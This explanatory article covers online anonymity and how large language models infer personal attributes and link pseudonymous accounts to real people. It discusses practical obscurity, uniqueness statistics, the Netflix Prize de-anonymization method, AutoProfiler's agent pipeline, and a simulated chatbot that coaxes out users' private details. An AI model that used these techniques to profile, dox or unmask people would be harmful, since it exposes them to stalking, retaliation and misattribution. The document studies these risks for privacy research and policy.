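# How AI links pseudonymous accounts to real people, who uses such profiles, and what can still protect anonymity

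## What online anonymity is and what has protected it

Online anonymity is the ability to read, write, buy or complain on the internet without other people learning who you are. Complete anonymity is fairly rare. Most people who hide their names online use a pseudonym that they keep for years, a practice far older than the internet. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers as "Publius", and Ruane (2026), in *Americans Have the Right to Be Anonymous Online*, counts dozens of other writers of the American founding who used pen names, including Patrick Henry and Noah Webster. People now use pseudonyms online to ask about an illness, describe a bad marriage or criticise an employer.

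An invented name has always been weak protection. Over time, many people write enough for a patient reader to work out who they are, and they stayed anonymous mostly because nobody had the patience. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that reading for little money.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous, confidential

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), published by the Internet Architecture Board, a body that guides the internet's technical design, defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of people who look the same. The size of this group, called the anonymity set, depends on what the observer already knows. For example, a stranger reading an unsigned complaint about night shifts on a children's ward might think any of several thousand nurses could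 have written it, while the ward manager could narrow it down to six people, and perhaps to two.

A pseudonym is a name that someone uses in one setting and keeps separate from their other names. A pseudonymous account has a stable name that is not publicly tied to its owner's legal identity. The stable name lets other users come to know and trust the account, but it also weakens the owner's anonymity. Unlike an unsigned note, an account with ten years of posts links all the clues in them to one name. Cooper and colleagues point out that a pseudonym protects better when its owner attaches less personal data to it and uses it less often and in fewer settings. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* describes the same trade-off in databases, where replacing names with codes may keep the names confidential but also make it easier to link records about one person.

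Confidentiality means that somebody knows who you are and keeps it from everyone else. A newspaper's source has this kind of protection, and so does the user of a platform that holds a phone number or an email address. It can fail through a leak, a break-in or a legal demand. Ruane describes an attempt by the US Department of Homeland Security to make Meta hand over data about the people behind Montco Community Watch, an account that posted sightings of immigration agents. Because Meta held the data, the department didn't have to infer anything from the posts. Meta told the account's owners, who went to court.

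### From scattered traces to a name

Suppose a nurse called Ines Falk writes on a health-care forum as saltmarsh_owl. Someone reads four years of her posts and notes that she works nights with children, has a twin brother who bakes, owns a three-legged greyhound and hates the new rota software. This is profiling, which means assembling facts and inferences about one person from many traces, and it can be done without knowing the person's name.

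Attribute inference is deducing a personal fact that someone has not stated. For example, a pseudonymous user might never mention where she lives, but say that she takes a ferry to work and once complain about a tram strike in a particular week. Together, these details suggest Gothenburg. The inference could be wrong, because Helsinki also has ferries and trams, and only the date of the strike distinguishes the two cities.

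On a site for greyhound owners, a second account with an unrelated name posts pictures of a three-legged dog and complains about night shifts. Concluding that both accounts belong to the same person is called linkage, and it doesn't by itself reveal who that person is. Finding the real person behind an account is called deanonymization. In this example, the greyhound account once recommended a bakery, and the baker's own page has a photograph captioned "my sister Ines", which suggests that the accounts belong to Ines.

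Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymization as profiling followed by matching. It also uses the word for linking two pseudonymous accounts whose owner stays unknown, which is very different for the owner from being identified.

The facts on the list identified Ines Falk only in combination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. A camera films a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. A fact that identifies someone only when combined with others is called a quasi-identifier. The EDPB also defines identification more broadly than people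 do in everyday speech. It considers a person identified once someone can tell them apart from others in some context and treat them differently. By that standard, saltmarsh_owl might count as identified well before anyone reaches the bakery.

Posts are the most obvious trace people leave online, but there are others. Stylometry identifies authors by their writing habits, and Lermen and colleagues give the example of a person who never capitalises sentences. People also reuse usernames and post photographs that show a street or a dog. The image files can carry metadata, such as when and where someone took the picture. A website can recognise a returning visitor by an unusual combination of browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone. Purchases leave records with shops and banks, and conversations with AI assistants now leave traces too. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on disguising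 queries to AI assistants, is motivated by the concern that an assistant can collect sensitive details from what users ask and use them for other purposes, including profiling.

Other people leave some of the traces that can identify a person. The EDPB notes that identifying facts may concern relatives, friends or possessions. Even if Ines Falk had been careful about everything she wrote, her brother's caption would still be there.

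### Practical obscurity

All the information in the invented case was already public, but it was hard to find and piece together. That difficulty, which lawyers call practical obscurity, protected the nurse.

According to Schulz, the idea entered American freedom-of-information law through the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The case concerned a "rap sheet", the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group wanted the sheet, if one existed, on Charles Medico, an officer of a company that a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime figures. They argued that arrests and convictions were already public events, so Medico had almost no privacy left to lose. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might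 find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that if the facts had really been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for them. It added that computers retain information that people would otherwise have forgotten long ago. The FBI normally kept rap sheets until their subjects turned 80.

The ruling allowed the government to withhold a compilation. It did not stop anyone with enough time and money from touring the courthouses.

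Search engines later made much of that touring unnecessary. *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), decided by the European Court of Justice, began when Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name brought up two newspaper pages from 1998. They announced a property auction over social security debts, a matter that had been closed for years. Spain's data protection agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had a legal justification for printing the notices, but upheld the one against Google. The Court held that a search on a name lets any internet user build a "more or less detailed profile" of a person from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. A search engine may therefore have to remove links from the results for someone's name even when the page itself is lawful and stays online. The person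 need not show that the link harms them. The links can remain if the public has a stronger interest in the information, for example because of the person's role in public life.

This remedy, called delisting, restores some obscurity but not secrecy. The notice remains in the newspaper's archive, and a search that does not use the name may still find it. Delisting also does little for someone like saltmarsh_owl, because anyone trying to identify her does not start with her name.

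Both rulings reflect a more general claim, that the cost of surveillance has protected ordinary people more than secrecy has. Justice Samuel Alito made this claim in a concurring opinion in *US v. Jones* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a GPS device that tracked a suspect's car for four weeks. Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for a month would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, so investigators rarely did it.

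Lermen and colleagues apply the argument to pseudonymous accounts. Earlier matching methods needed either structured data, such as tables of film ratings, or many hours of work by a skilled investigator, which went to high-value targets. They argue that large language models (LLMs) use the same signals an investigator would, and that the main change is the lower cost, which was between $1 and $4 per profile in one experiment. That experiment used an LLM agent, a model that searches, uses tools and decides its next step without a person directing each one. The agent can take a description of an account's owner, search the web for candidates, compare them with the description, and either return a name or give up.

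They conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for pseudonymous users. That conclusion depends on how often the searches succeed, since a low price alone doesn't show that they work. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, emphasizes that people with no technical skill can now search, and that some of them will use the tools for stalking or impersonation. Some of the harms it lists are anecdotal, such as assistants finding pets' names, which people use as answers to security questions, or the former names of transgender people.

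The argument that the effort of searching protected people needs some qualification. Obscurity never protected everyone equally, since a person with an obsessive former partner could not count on that partner giving up. Secrecy also still offers some protection, because no search can find a fact that nobody recorded. But the argument does refute the idea that gathering public facts is harmless because they were already public. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog calls this idea the "public information fallacy", and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an analysis of a dataset scraped from the web to train AI, applies the point to companies that harvest personal pages in bulk.

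Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is anonymous if no one is reasonably likely to identify the person it describes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains that a method of identification may not count if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. As a method becomes faster, cheaper and less laborious, it is harder to exclude on those grounds. Data that counted as anonymous can therefore become personal data again, even if the records haven't changed.

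### Three aims an attacker may have

Lermen and colleagues separate three tasks, which differ in what the attacker has at the start.

One goal is to identify the owner of an account from its posts. An employer may want this after reading an unflattering description of its offices, as may police investigating a threat or a government that objects to a critic. Someone may also want to dox the owner, which means publishing their identity against their will. People who already know the owner can identify them more easily. In the rap-sheet case, the Supreme Court recalled an earlier dispute over Air Force Academy disciplinary summaries, in which it had acknowledged that former classmates might recognise a cadet even with the name removed.

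Another task is to find a known person's hidden account. The attacker starts with a name and often has much more, such as a CV, photographs and a list of friends. A stalker may be looking for the new account of someone who has blocked them, and a hostile state may suspect an exile of running a dissident channel. Others are just curious or cautious. The Supreme Court observed that if reporters could have Medico's record, so could anyone deciding whether to employ him, rent him a house or lend him money. The particular difficulty with this task is that the person may have no hidden account, and an attacker who won't accept that will wrongly link them to someone else's.

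The remaining aim is to link several accounts belonging to one unknown person. This is often all an advertiser needs. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a list of the pages each visitor has read, labelled with a code derived from the visitor's device. The company links the visits, profiles the visitor and chooses adverts without receiving a name or email address. Other attackers link accounts as a step towards identifying the person, because the combined profile contains more information and a name found through any one account applies to all of them.

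The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify someone includes partners, neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, which domestic law may not restrain. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to try, because motives are hard to assess and change over time. An attacker also does not need the skill if they can easily hire someone who has it.

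### Right guesses and wrong ones

A sailing club with ten members and a forum with ten pseudonymous accounts can illustrate how to judge how well such an attack works. The attacker has the club's membership list, and the ten people on it are the candidate pool, the set among which the attacker looks for a match. Eight of the accounts belong to eight different members. The other two belong to outsiders, so they have no correct match on the list. The club secretary knows who owns each account, and her knowledge is the ground truth, the correct answers used to check the attacker's guesses.

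Suppose an attacker is trying to identify ten accounts, eight of which are findable. The attacker names five and gets four right. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, here four out of five, or 80%. Recall is the share of findable targets correctly identified, here four out of eight, or 50%. If the attacker names all ten and gets six right, recall rises to 75% but precision drops to 60%. If the attacker names only two, both correctly, precision is 100% but recall is 25%. Neither number means much alone, so Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed level of precision.

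The chance of correctly naming an account's owner also depends on the pool of candidates. If the owner is one of two candidates, a random guess is right half the time, but with ten thousand candidates it is almost never right. If most of the forum's accounts belonged to people outside the pool, even a careful guess would probably be wrong.

Each wrong guess that names someone links a real person to an account that isn't theirs. Cooper and colleagues list this as a separate harm, misattribution, which can make people lose money or reputation over things they never did. An attacker who names the owners of 10,000 accounts with 90% precision gets 1,000 of them wrong and, without someone who can confirm the matches, has no sure way of telling which.

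## Theory: how few facts single out one person

An attacker who starts with everyone in the world as a candidate has to learn more about the target than one who starts with ten members of a sailing club. In information theory, a fact that rules out half the remaining candidates supplies one bit of information. Halving 33 times can narrow 2³³ people, or roughly 8.6 billion, to one, so 33 bits are enough to pick out anyone among the world's 8.3 billion people.

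A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. A birthday without the year is true of about one person in 365 and supplies 8.5 bits. If one person in 10,000 owned a three-legged dog, learning that saltmarsh_owl had one would supply 13.3 bits. When facts are independent, their bits add up.

The same kind of fact can narrow the search much more for one person than for another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared two American ZIP codes using 2007 figures. Knowing that someone lived in 90210, in Beverly Hills, gave 18.2 bits towards identifying them among the world's population, because 21,733 people lived there. Knowing that they lived in 40203, a part of Louisville with 452 residents, gave 23.8 bits. Facts can also overlap. Learning that a stranger is a Capricorn gives 3.6 bits, but only 1.6 to someone who already knows that the stranger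 was born in December, and none to someone who knows the birthday.

### Postcode, birth date and sex

Identifying one person among about 326 million Americans takes a little over 28 bits of information. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook estimates that a ZIP code supplies 13.8 bits on average, a full date of birth 14.9 and sex 1. Together these total 29.7 bits, which looks like enough to identify everyone.

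People are not spread evenly over the possible combinations of birth date and sex, so some combinations have two or three people and others have none. Cook (2018), in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, takes an average ZIP code of 9,330 people and, assuming a 78-year lifespan, counts 56,940 possible combinations. If the residents fell into these at random, about 85% would have a combination to themselves. But most Americans live in ZIP codes with more people than the average one. Cook's figure of 13.8 bits of information from a ZIP code corresponds to one with about 23,000 people, where the same calculation gives 67%.

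Age and place are also correlated, most obviously in university towns. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) reports that a 19-year-old woman in College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. About ten of them probably also shared her date of birth.

The most famous estimate is higher than these sums suggest. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census data and found that ZIP code, sex and date of birth probably made 87% of Americans unique. The figure fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county. Golle repeated the ZIP code analysis and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

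The census tables Golle used listed how many men and women of each age lived in each ZIP code, but not their birthdays, so he assumed births were spread evenly over the year. If *n* people share a ZIP code, sex and year of birth, the chance that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. The median American under 50 belonged to a group of 200, which gives a 58% chance of being unique.

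Golle could not explain the gap between the two estimates but suspected that it came partly from the coarse age data available by ZIP code for 1990. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If there were no more people than combinations, she counted everyone in the band as likely to be unique, and otherwise she counted no one. But people can share a birth date and sex even when there are enough combinations for everyone. One New York ZIP code had 37,077 residents spread fairly evenly over the age bands, and her rule counted all of them as unique. If they had been distributed at random among the combinations, only about half would have been unique.

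Golle's figure is therefore the safer one to quote. His results for 2000 also show how much depends on the exact date of birth:

| Known besides sex | Unique within county | Unique within ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date of birth | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

People who are not unique may still have little anonymity. Sex, county and full date of birth made 14.8% of Americans unique, but put 43.6% in groups of five or fewer, small enough that an attacker could check each person by hand.

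### Four places and times

People's movements identify them more reliably than demographic facts do. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four of these locations, with their times, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

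This is less surprising when measured in bits. Choosing one person from 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits, so four independent points need to supply only about five each, as much as a fact true of one person in 35. Being near a particular antenna at a particular hour is usually much rarer than that. Coarser data gives little protection, because uniqueness falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would keep about four-fifths of the uniqueness.

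The result varies with how much people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China.

Some researchers objected that the high percentages came from small datasets. One of them, El Emam, estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out only 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of records from a million people. With three points, the share who were unique fell from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. They also checked El Emam's method, which assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double. From a sample of 200,000 people and two known points,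 it predicted that 30% of the million would be unique, but about 70% were.

For a country of 60 million, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of people. This estimate comes from a statistical model and relies on the assumption that patterns in the million people hold for the rest of the population. Their lower bound, which depends on fewer assumptions, is only 22%, though it rises to 87% with a fifth point. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but size alone is poor protection, because an attacker needs only 3.3 more bits of information to single out someone in a pool ten times as large.

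### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It had removed the names but left the ratings and their dates. Netflix told contestants that they probably couldn't identify even their own records reliably, because it had included only a sample of its subscribers and altered some of the data.

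Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) that neither precaution worked. They found two acquaintances' records and compared them with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

The attacker in their method knows the approximate scores and dates of a few of the target's film ratings and wants to find the rest of the target's record. One film reveals little because hundreds of other subscribers have usually rated it too, so the attacker has to combine several.

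The attacker first gives each film a weight of 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a rare film counts for more than a popular one. The attacker then scores every record in the dataset by adding the weights of the films that match, with more credit when the stars and dates are closer. Finally, the attacker divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely all the scores vary. The attacker accepts the best record if the result is at least 1.5 and otherwise abstains.

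Suppose a colleague remembers that the target rated a blockbuster, a documentary and an obscure horror film, and roughly when. There are three candidates, A, B and C. To keep the arithmetic simple, each film either matches or doesn't, and logarithms are base 10.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | match | match | match |
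| Documentary | 1,000 | 0.33 | no | match | no |
| Horror film | 10 | 1.00 | match | no | no |
| **Score** | | | **1.20** | **0.53** | **0.20** |

A and B each match two films, but A scores higher because one of its matches is the horror film. The gap between their scores is 0.67, or 1.6 standard deviations of 0.42 each, so the attacker accepts A. A never rated the documentary, but the colleague may have misremembered, and the method allows for some mistakes.

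If B had rated the horror film as well, B would match everything the colleague remembers and score 1.53, against 1.20 for A. But the gap would be 0.33, only 0.6 times the standard deviation of 0.57. The attacker would therefore abstain, because a perfect match isn't enough if another candidate is nearly as good.

Abstaining mattered because Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target might not be among them. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by running the attack, deleting the target's record and running the attack again. With enough known ratings, the method usually found the record when it was present and reported no match after it was deleted.

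To measure how much an attacker needs to know, the researchers drew facts from the records themselves and added errors. Eight film ratings with dates were enough to pick out 99% of records, even when two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight candidates. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular could still pick out 84%.

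Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved that the number of facts an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. If a wrong record had an even chance of matching each known fact, it would match all *m* facts with probability 1/2ᵐ. An attacker searching *N* records would expect about *N*/2ᵐ false matches, and each further fact would halve that number. Real film records overlap much less. For most Netflix subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had a list of films that was even half the same.

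These percentages apply to an attacker who already has fairly accurate facts about someone in the dataset, and they don't show how often a stranger could collect such facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov looked for them on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. IMDb's terms of service restricted automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users. They matched two of these users to Netflix records, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best candidates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than 2. They had no ground truth to confirm the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance. One of the matched Netflix records included strong opinions on political films and ratings of religious ones, none of which the person had posted on IMDb.

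### Why k-anonymity fails

Data publishers already had a defence against matching, called k-anonymity. The publisher decides which facts an outsider might know, such as ZIP code, birth date and sex, which are called quasi-identifiers. It then blurs or deletes values until every combination of them in the data appears in at least *k* records. If *k* is 5, an attacker who knows all three facts about someone finds at least five matching records and cannot tell which one belongs to that person.

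Making facts less precise can protect people reasonably well when only a few facts are involved. In Golle's data, replacing the full date of birth with the year put 90% of Americans under 50 in groups of at least 40. But if all the records in a group list the same illness, the attacker learns the target's illness without knowing which record is theirs.

With film ratings, the publisher cannot separate quasi-identifiers from the other data, because a colleague might know about any film the target has seen, which makes every film a possible quasi-identifier. Twenty films that a subscriber either has or hasn't rated allow more than a million combinations, over twice the number of subscribers in the dataset, and the catalogue had thousands of films. To put everybody in a group of five matching records, Netflix would have had to remove most of the differences in taste that contestants needed for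 their predictions. Keeping only the popular films would not have helped much either, because unpopular items together account for most of the entries in this kind of data.

Ordinary demographic records can also single people out once they have enough columns. Fifteen demographic facts would single out an estimated 99.98% of people in Massachusetts, according to *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019).

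### From a unique record to a name

A record can be unique to one person without revealing that person's name. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticised politicians and privacy campaigners for quoting the 33-bit figure as though any sufficiently detailed record revealed whose it was. It distinguished recognising someone you have seen before from knowing that the person is Bob. To learn the name, an attacker needs a reference database that contains some of the same facts alongside names.

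Sweeney's best-known demonstration used a voter list to identify a patient. In 1997 she found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data that had been stripped of names. She had paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave each voter's name, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Weld was the only man on it with his birth date and ZIP code.

But *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) points out that the voter list had 54,805 people on it, while the city had about 99,000. An attacker could not have used the list to name any of the missing 45%, and any one of them might have shared the details of a voter who looked unique. Barth-Jones argues that the match was certain only because Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony and newspapers had reported his hospital stay.

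Rocher and colleagues later estimated a 58% chance that Weld was the only person who fit those three facts and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second figure is higher because a match can be right by luck even when two people fit. If the hospital data had also recorded that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. Gaps in a reference list do protect people, as Barth-Jones argues, but one more fact can remove most of that protection.

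A later study by Sweeney's team gives a rough idea of how many unique people an attacker can name. The team examined 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had made genetic and health data public. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter lists and other public records, the team named 241 of the 579, or 42%, which is well below either estimate of how many Americans are unique on those facts. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames and other variants of first names.

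All of these attacks also needed structured data, such as a column of birth dates or a list of dated ratings, which a program can compare directly. The posts of saltmarsh_owl contain more than enough bits to single her out, in what she mentions and how she writes. But the Netflix formula cannot compare a complaint about night shifts with a caption on a baker's website.

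## Experiments on what can be inferred from posts, style, images and phone data

A large language model can turn loose writing into a list of personal facts, which the Netflix formula could not do. Suppose someone posts this on a forum: "Cookie table was empty by nine, and when I got home from the wedding somebody had moved my chair and taken my parking spot." The comment names no place, but a table of home-baked cookies at a wedding is a custom of western Pennsylvania and eastern Ohio, best known in Pittsburgh and Youngstown. Saving a shovelled parking space with a chair is a habit in Pittsburgh, Chicago, Boston and a few other cities. Pittsburgh fits both clues, so a model would probably infer that the writer lives there. It could be wrong, since the writer might be a Chicagoan who married into a Pittsburgh family.

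Anyone from Pittsburgh could make the same inference. The model's advantage is that it knows a little about the habits of almost everywhere.

### Facts from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of this ability. It used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 on forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. Reddit doesn't record its users' incomes or birthplaces, so the researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling them with what they could infer about eight attributes. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models were given only the comments. For the main test, the researchers kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" about.

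GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of these labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). Staab and colleagues put the cost at 1/100 of that for human labellers, and the time at 1/240.

The models also had some trouble with labels that people found hard. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% on the labels the researchers found easiest to 69% on the hardest. The exception was labels that people usually had to look up, for example because a comment mentioned a local drink. GPT-4 got 84% of those right without searching.

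All these figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, and the researchers never asked the Reddit users whether the labels were correct. If a woman's posts about her work led both the model and the labellers to assume she was a man, the test would count the model's answer as correct. Dropping the doubtful labels probably removed some of the hardest cases. The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful reader could find, in profiles chosen because they were likely to contain such facts.

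A chatbot could also get people to reveal such facts. Staab and colleagues simulated one that chatted pleasantly while trying to find out its users' home location, age and sex. Over 224 conversations it got 59% of these details right, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. GPT-4 generated both sides of the conversations, so the result is only a rough guide to how real people would respond.

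### AutoProfiler

In that study, the researchers gave the model all of a person's comments at once and told it which facts to look for. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, describe a system called AutoProfiler that needs neither. It divides the work among four LLM agents, with roles borrowed from the way police profile unknown offenders:

- The Strategist decides what to do next and instructs the others.
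- The Retriever collects the target's posts and comments, ten at a time.
- The Extractor proposes personal facts, each with up to three possible values, the supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
- The Summarizer merges the new facts into the profile and sorts out duplicates and contradictions.

The agents repeat this cycle until no posts are left. Because they carry forward a compact profile instead of the posts, the system can handle people with more than 1,500 comments. It also picks up facts it was not asked to find. In one example, it inferred the writer's height from a remark about not fitting into a two-seater sports car.

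Du and colleagues first ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 facts per person. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier, but many had revealed their location, education or work. More than half of the facts concerned sensitive matters such as health, money or family. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts. They agreed with every fact that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, and 98% of the facts had such a score. Their agreement shows that the facts followed from the posts, though the posts themselves may have been false.

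The second test used 220 Twitter accounts whose owners' details were public. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler was right about 86% of the facts it inferred about the 100 most-followed individuals, 88% for 20 privacy researchers and 90% for 100 PhD students. Another copy of GPT-4 judged the results for the most-followed individuals, using its existing knowledge of them. The student result is more informative because the research team checked those facts by hand against homepages and professional profiles, and most of the students had only a few hundred followers. But the students tweeted under their real names and may have been less guarded than someone with a secret to keep.

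The third test used SynthPAI, a public collection of comments that language models wrote while playing 300 invented people. The correct answers come from the profiles that the models were given. The table compares AutoProfiler with the simpler, single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues. GPT-4 was the model in every column.

| Attribute | Single prompt, real Reddit users | Single prompt, invented users | AutoProfiler, invented users |
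|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 79% | 90% |
| Location | 86% | 80% | 88% |
| Age | 78% | 69% | 81% |
| Occupation | 72% | 74% | 95% |
| Education | 68% | 73% | 81% |
| Income | 63% | 67% | 76% |

Invented people might be too easy to profile, because a model wrote their comments to fit the same eight attributes that the test measures. The makers of SynthPAI tried to prevent this by removing explicit clues, and the single prompt did worse on the invented users for five of the eight attributes. But the invented users are also unrealistic because they wrote only 26 short comments each on average, while the active Reddit users in AutoProfiler's first test had written hundreds, many of them irrelevant. Du and colleagues tried to imitate some of this irrelevant material by replacing a tenth of each invented person's comments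 with someone else's, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

Their best-known claim is that AutoProfiler works more than 120 times as fast as a human profiler at a fiftieth of the cost. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds to profile a Twitter user and cost $0.59 at June 2024 prices. The researchers estimated from their own attempts that a person would need about an hour, and assumed a wage of $30 an hour. These are round numbers, and they don't show whether the person would have produced a better profile. Even if the human estimate were several times too high, the gap would still be very large.

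Correctly inferring a person's attributes does not necessarily identify them. For the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles, Du and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand and narrowed the candidates to between one and five people each, but they had no ground truth to confirm that the right person was among them. They also report that users who revealed sensitive facts tended to reveal fewer identifying ones, but their scoring nearly guarantees this result, because they ranked the most sensitive categories, secrets and health, as the least identifying.

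### Facts from adverts

People who never post anything still see adverts, which platforms choose partly by predicting who will respond to them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could infer facts about people from the adverts they saw. They used 435,314 adverts shown to 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. The users had volunteered to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts, and the researchers checked the model's inferences against the users' answers to a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers worry that an ordinary-looking extension, such as a coupon finder, could secretly collect the same advert data.

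Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert in words, guessed six attributes from each browsing session and then combined its notes on all of a user's sessions. Chen and colleagues compared its final guesses with random guesses weighted by Australian census and election data, and the model did much better on most attributes. But their volunteers were not typical Australians. Only 3% supported the Liberal–National Coalition, for example, while 37% supported Labor and 35% the Greens. A stricter comparison is with someone who always gives the commonest answer among the volunteers, which the study's demographic figures make it possible to calculate:

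| Attribute | Model | Weighted random guess | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 64% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 8% | 16% |

The adverts clearly carried information about age and gender. When the model got someone's age wrong, it was usually close, and its average error was less than one bracket. For education, employment and party, it barely did better than always guessing the most common answer, and for income it did worse. An attacker would not know the most common answers in advance, so this comparison slightly understates how useful the model would be to them, but the results still weaken the claim that advert streams reveal politics with high accuracy.

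Newer models could infer more from less data. From a single browsing session, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly only 59% of the time. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 reached 76%, close to the 74% average of six human guessers.

### Facts from phones

In the Priva-See study, participants judged whether the inferences about them were correct. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recruited 465 Americans who installed an app and gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and photos, plus reminders on iPhones. The app took at most ten photos from each phone, favouring screenshots, favourites and folders with names like "private". Two open models from Meta then inferred details about topics such as health, politics and relationships. A further step selected the five inferences that seemed most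 sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the app showed them to the participant.

Participants rated 49% of the inferences accurate, another 17% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Some of the accurate ones were very private, such as an ADHD diagnosis with the name of the medication. One included a car insurance policy number. The evidence was often mundane, like a calendar entry for an ultrasound or a contact with "Tinder" in the employer field.

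A person's own judgment is better ground truth than a stranger's guess, but the 49% is still hard to interpret because the system could select what to infer, including something vague. One inference described a suburban homeowner "with a moderate to high income level", which fits millions of people. Radway and colleagues note that large data brokers averaged only 24% accuracy in an earlier study, but those brokers had to give a person's gender and age bracket and could not pick an easier fact. However, the researchers limited the system to ten photos and about three minutes of computing per person, so they reasonably expect a large company with more data and better models to do better.

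Of the errors that participants explained, a third were wrong assumptions about income, often because the model assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. Low earners were overrepresented in the study, which may have made this mistake more common. In another 19%, the model got the timing wrong, for example by listing an activity the participant no longer did. In 12%, it attached a true fact to the wrong person. For example, it inferred from photos that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the rider was the participant's daughter.

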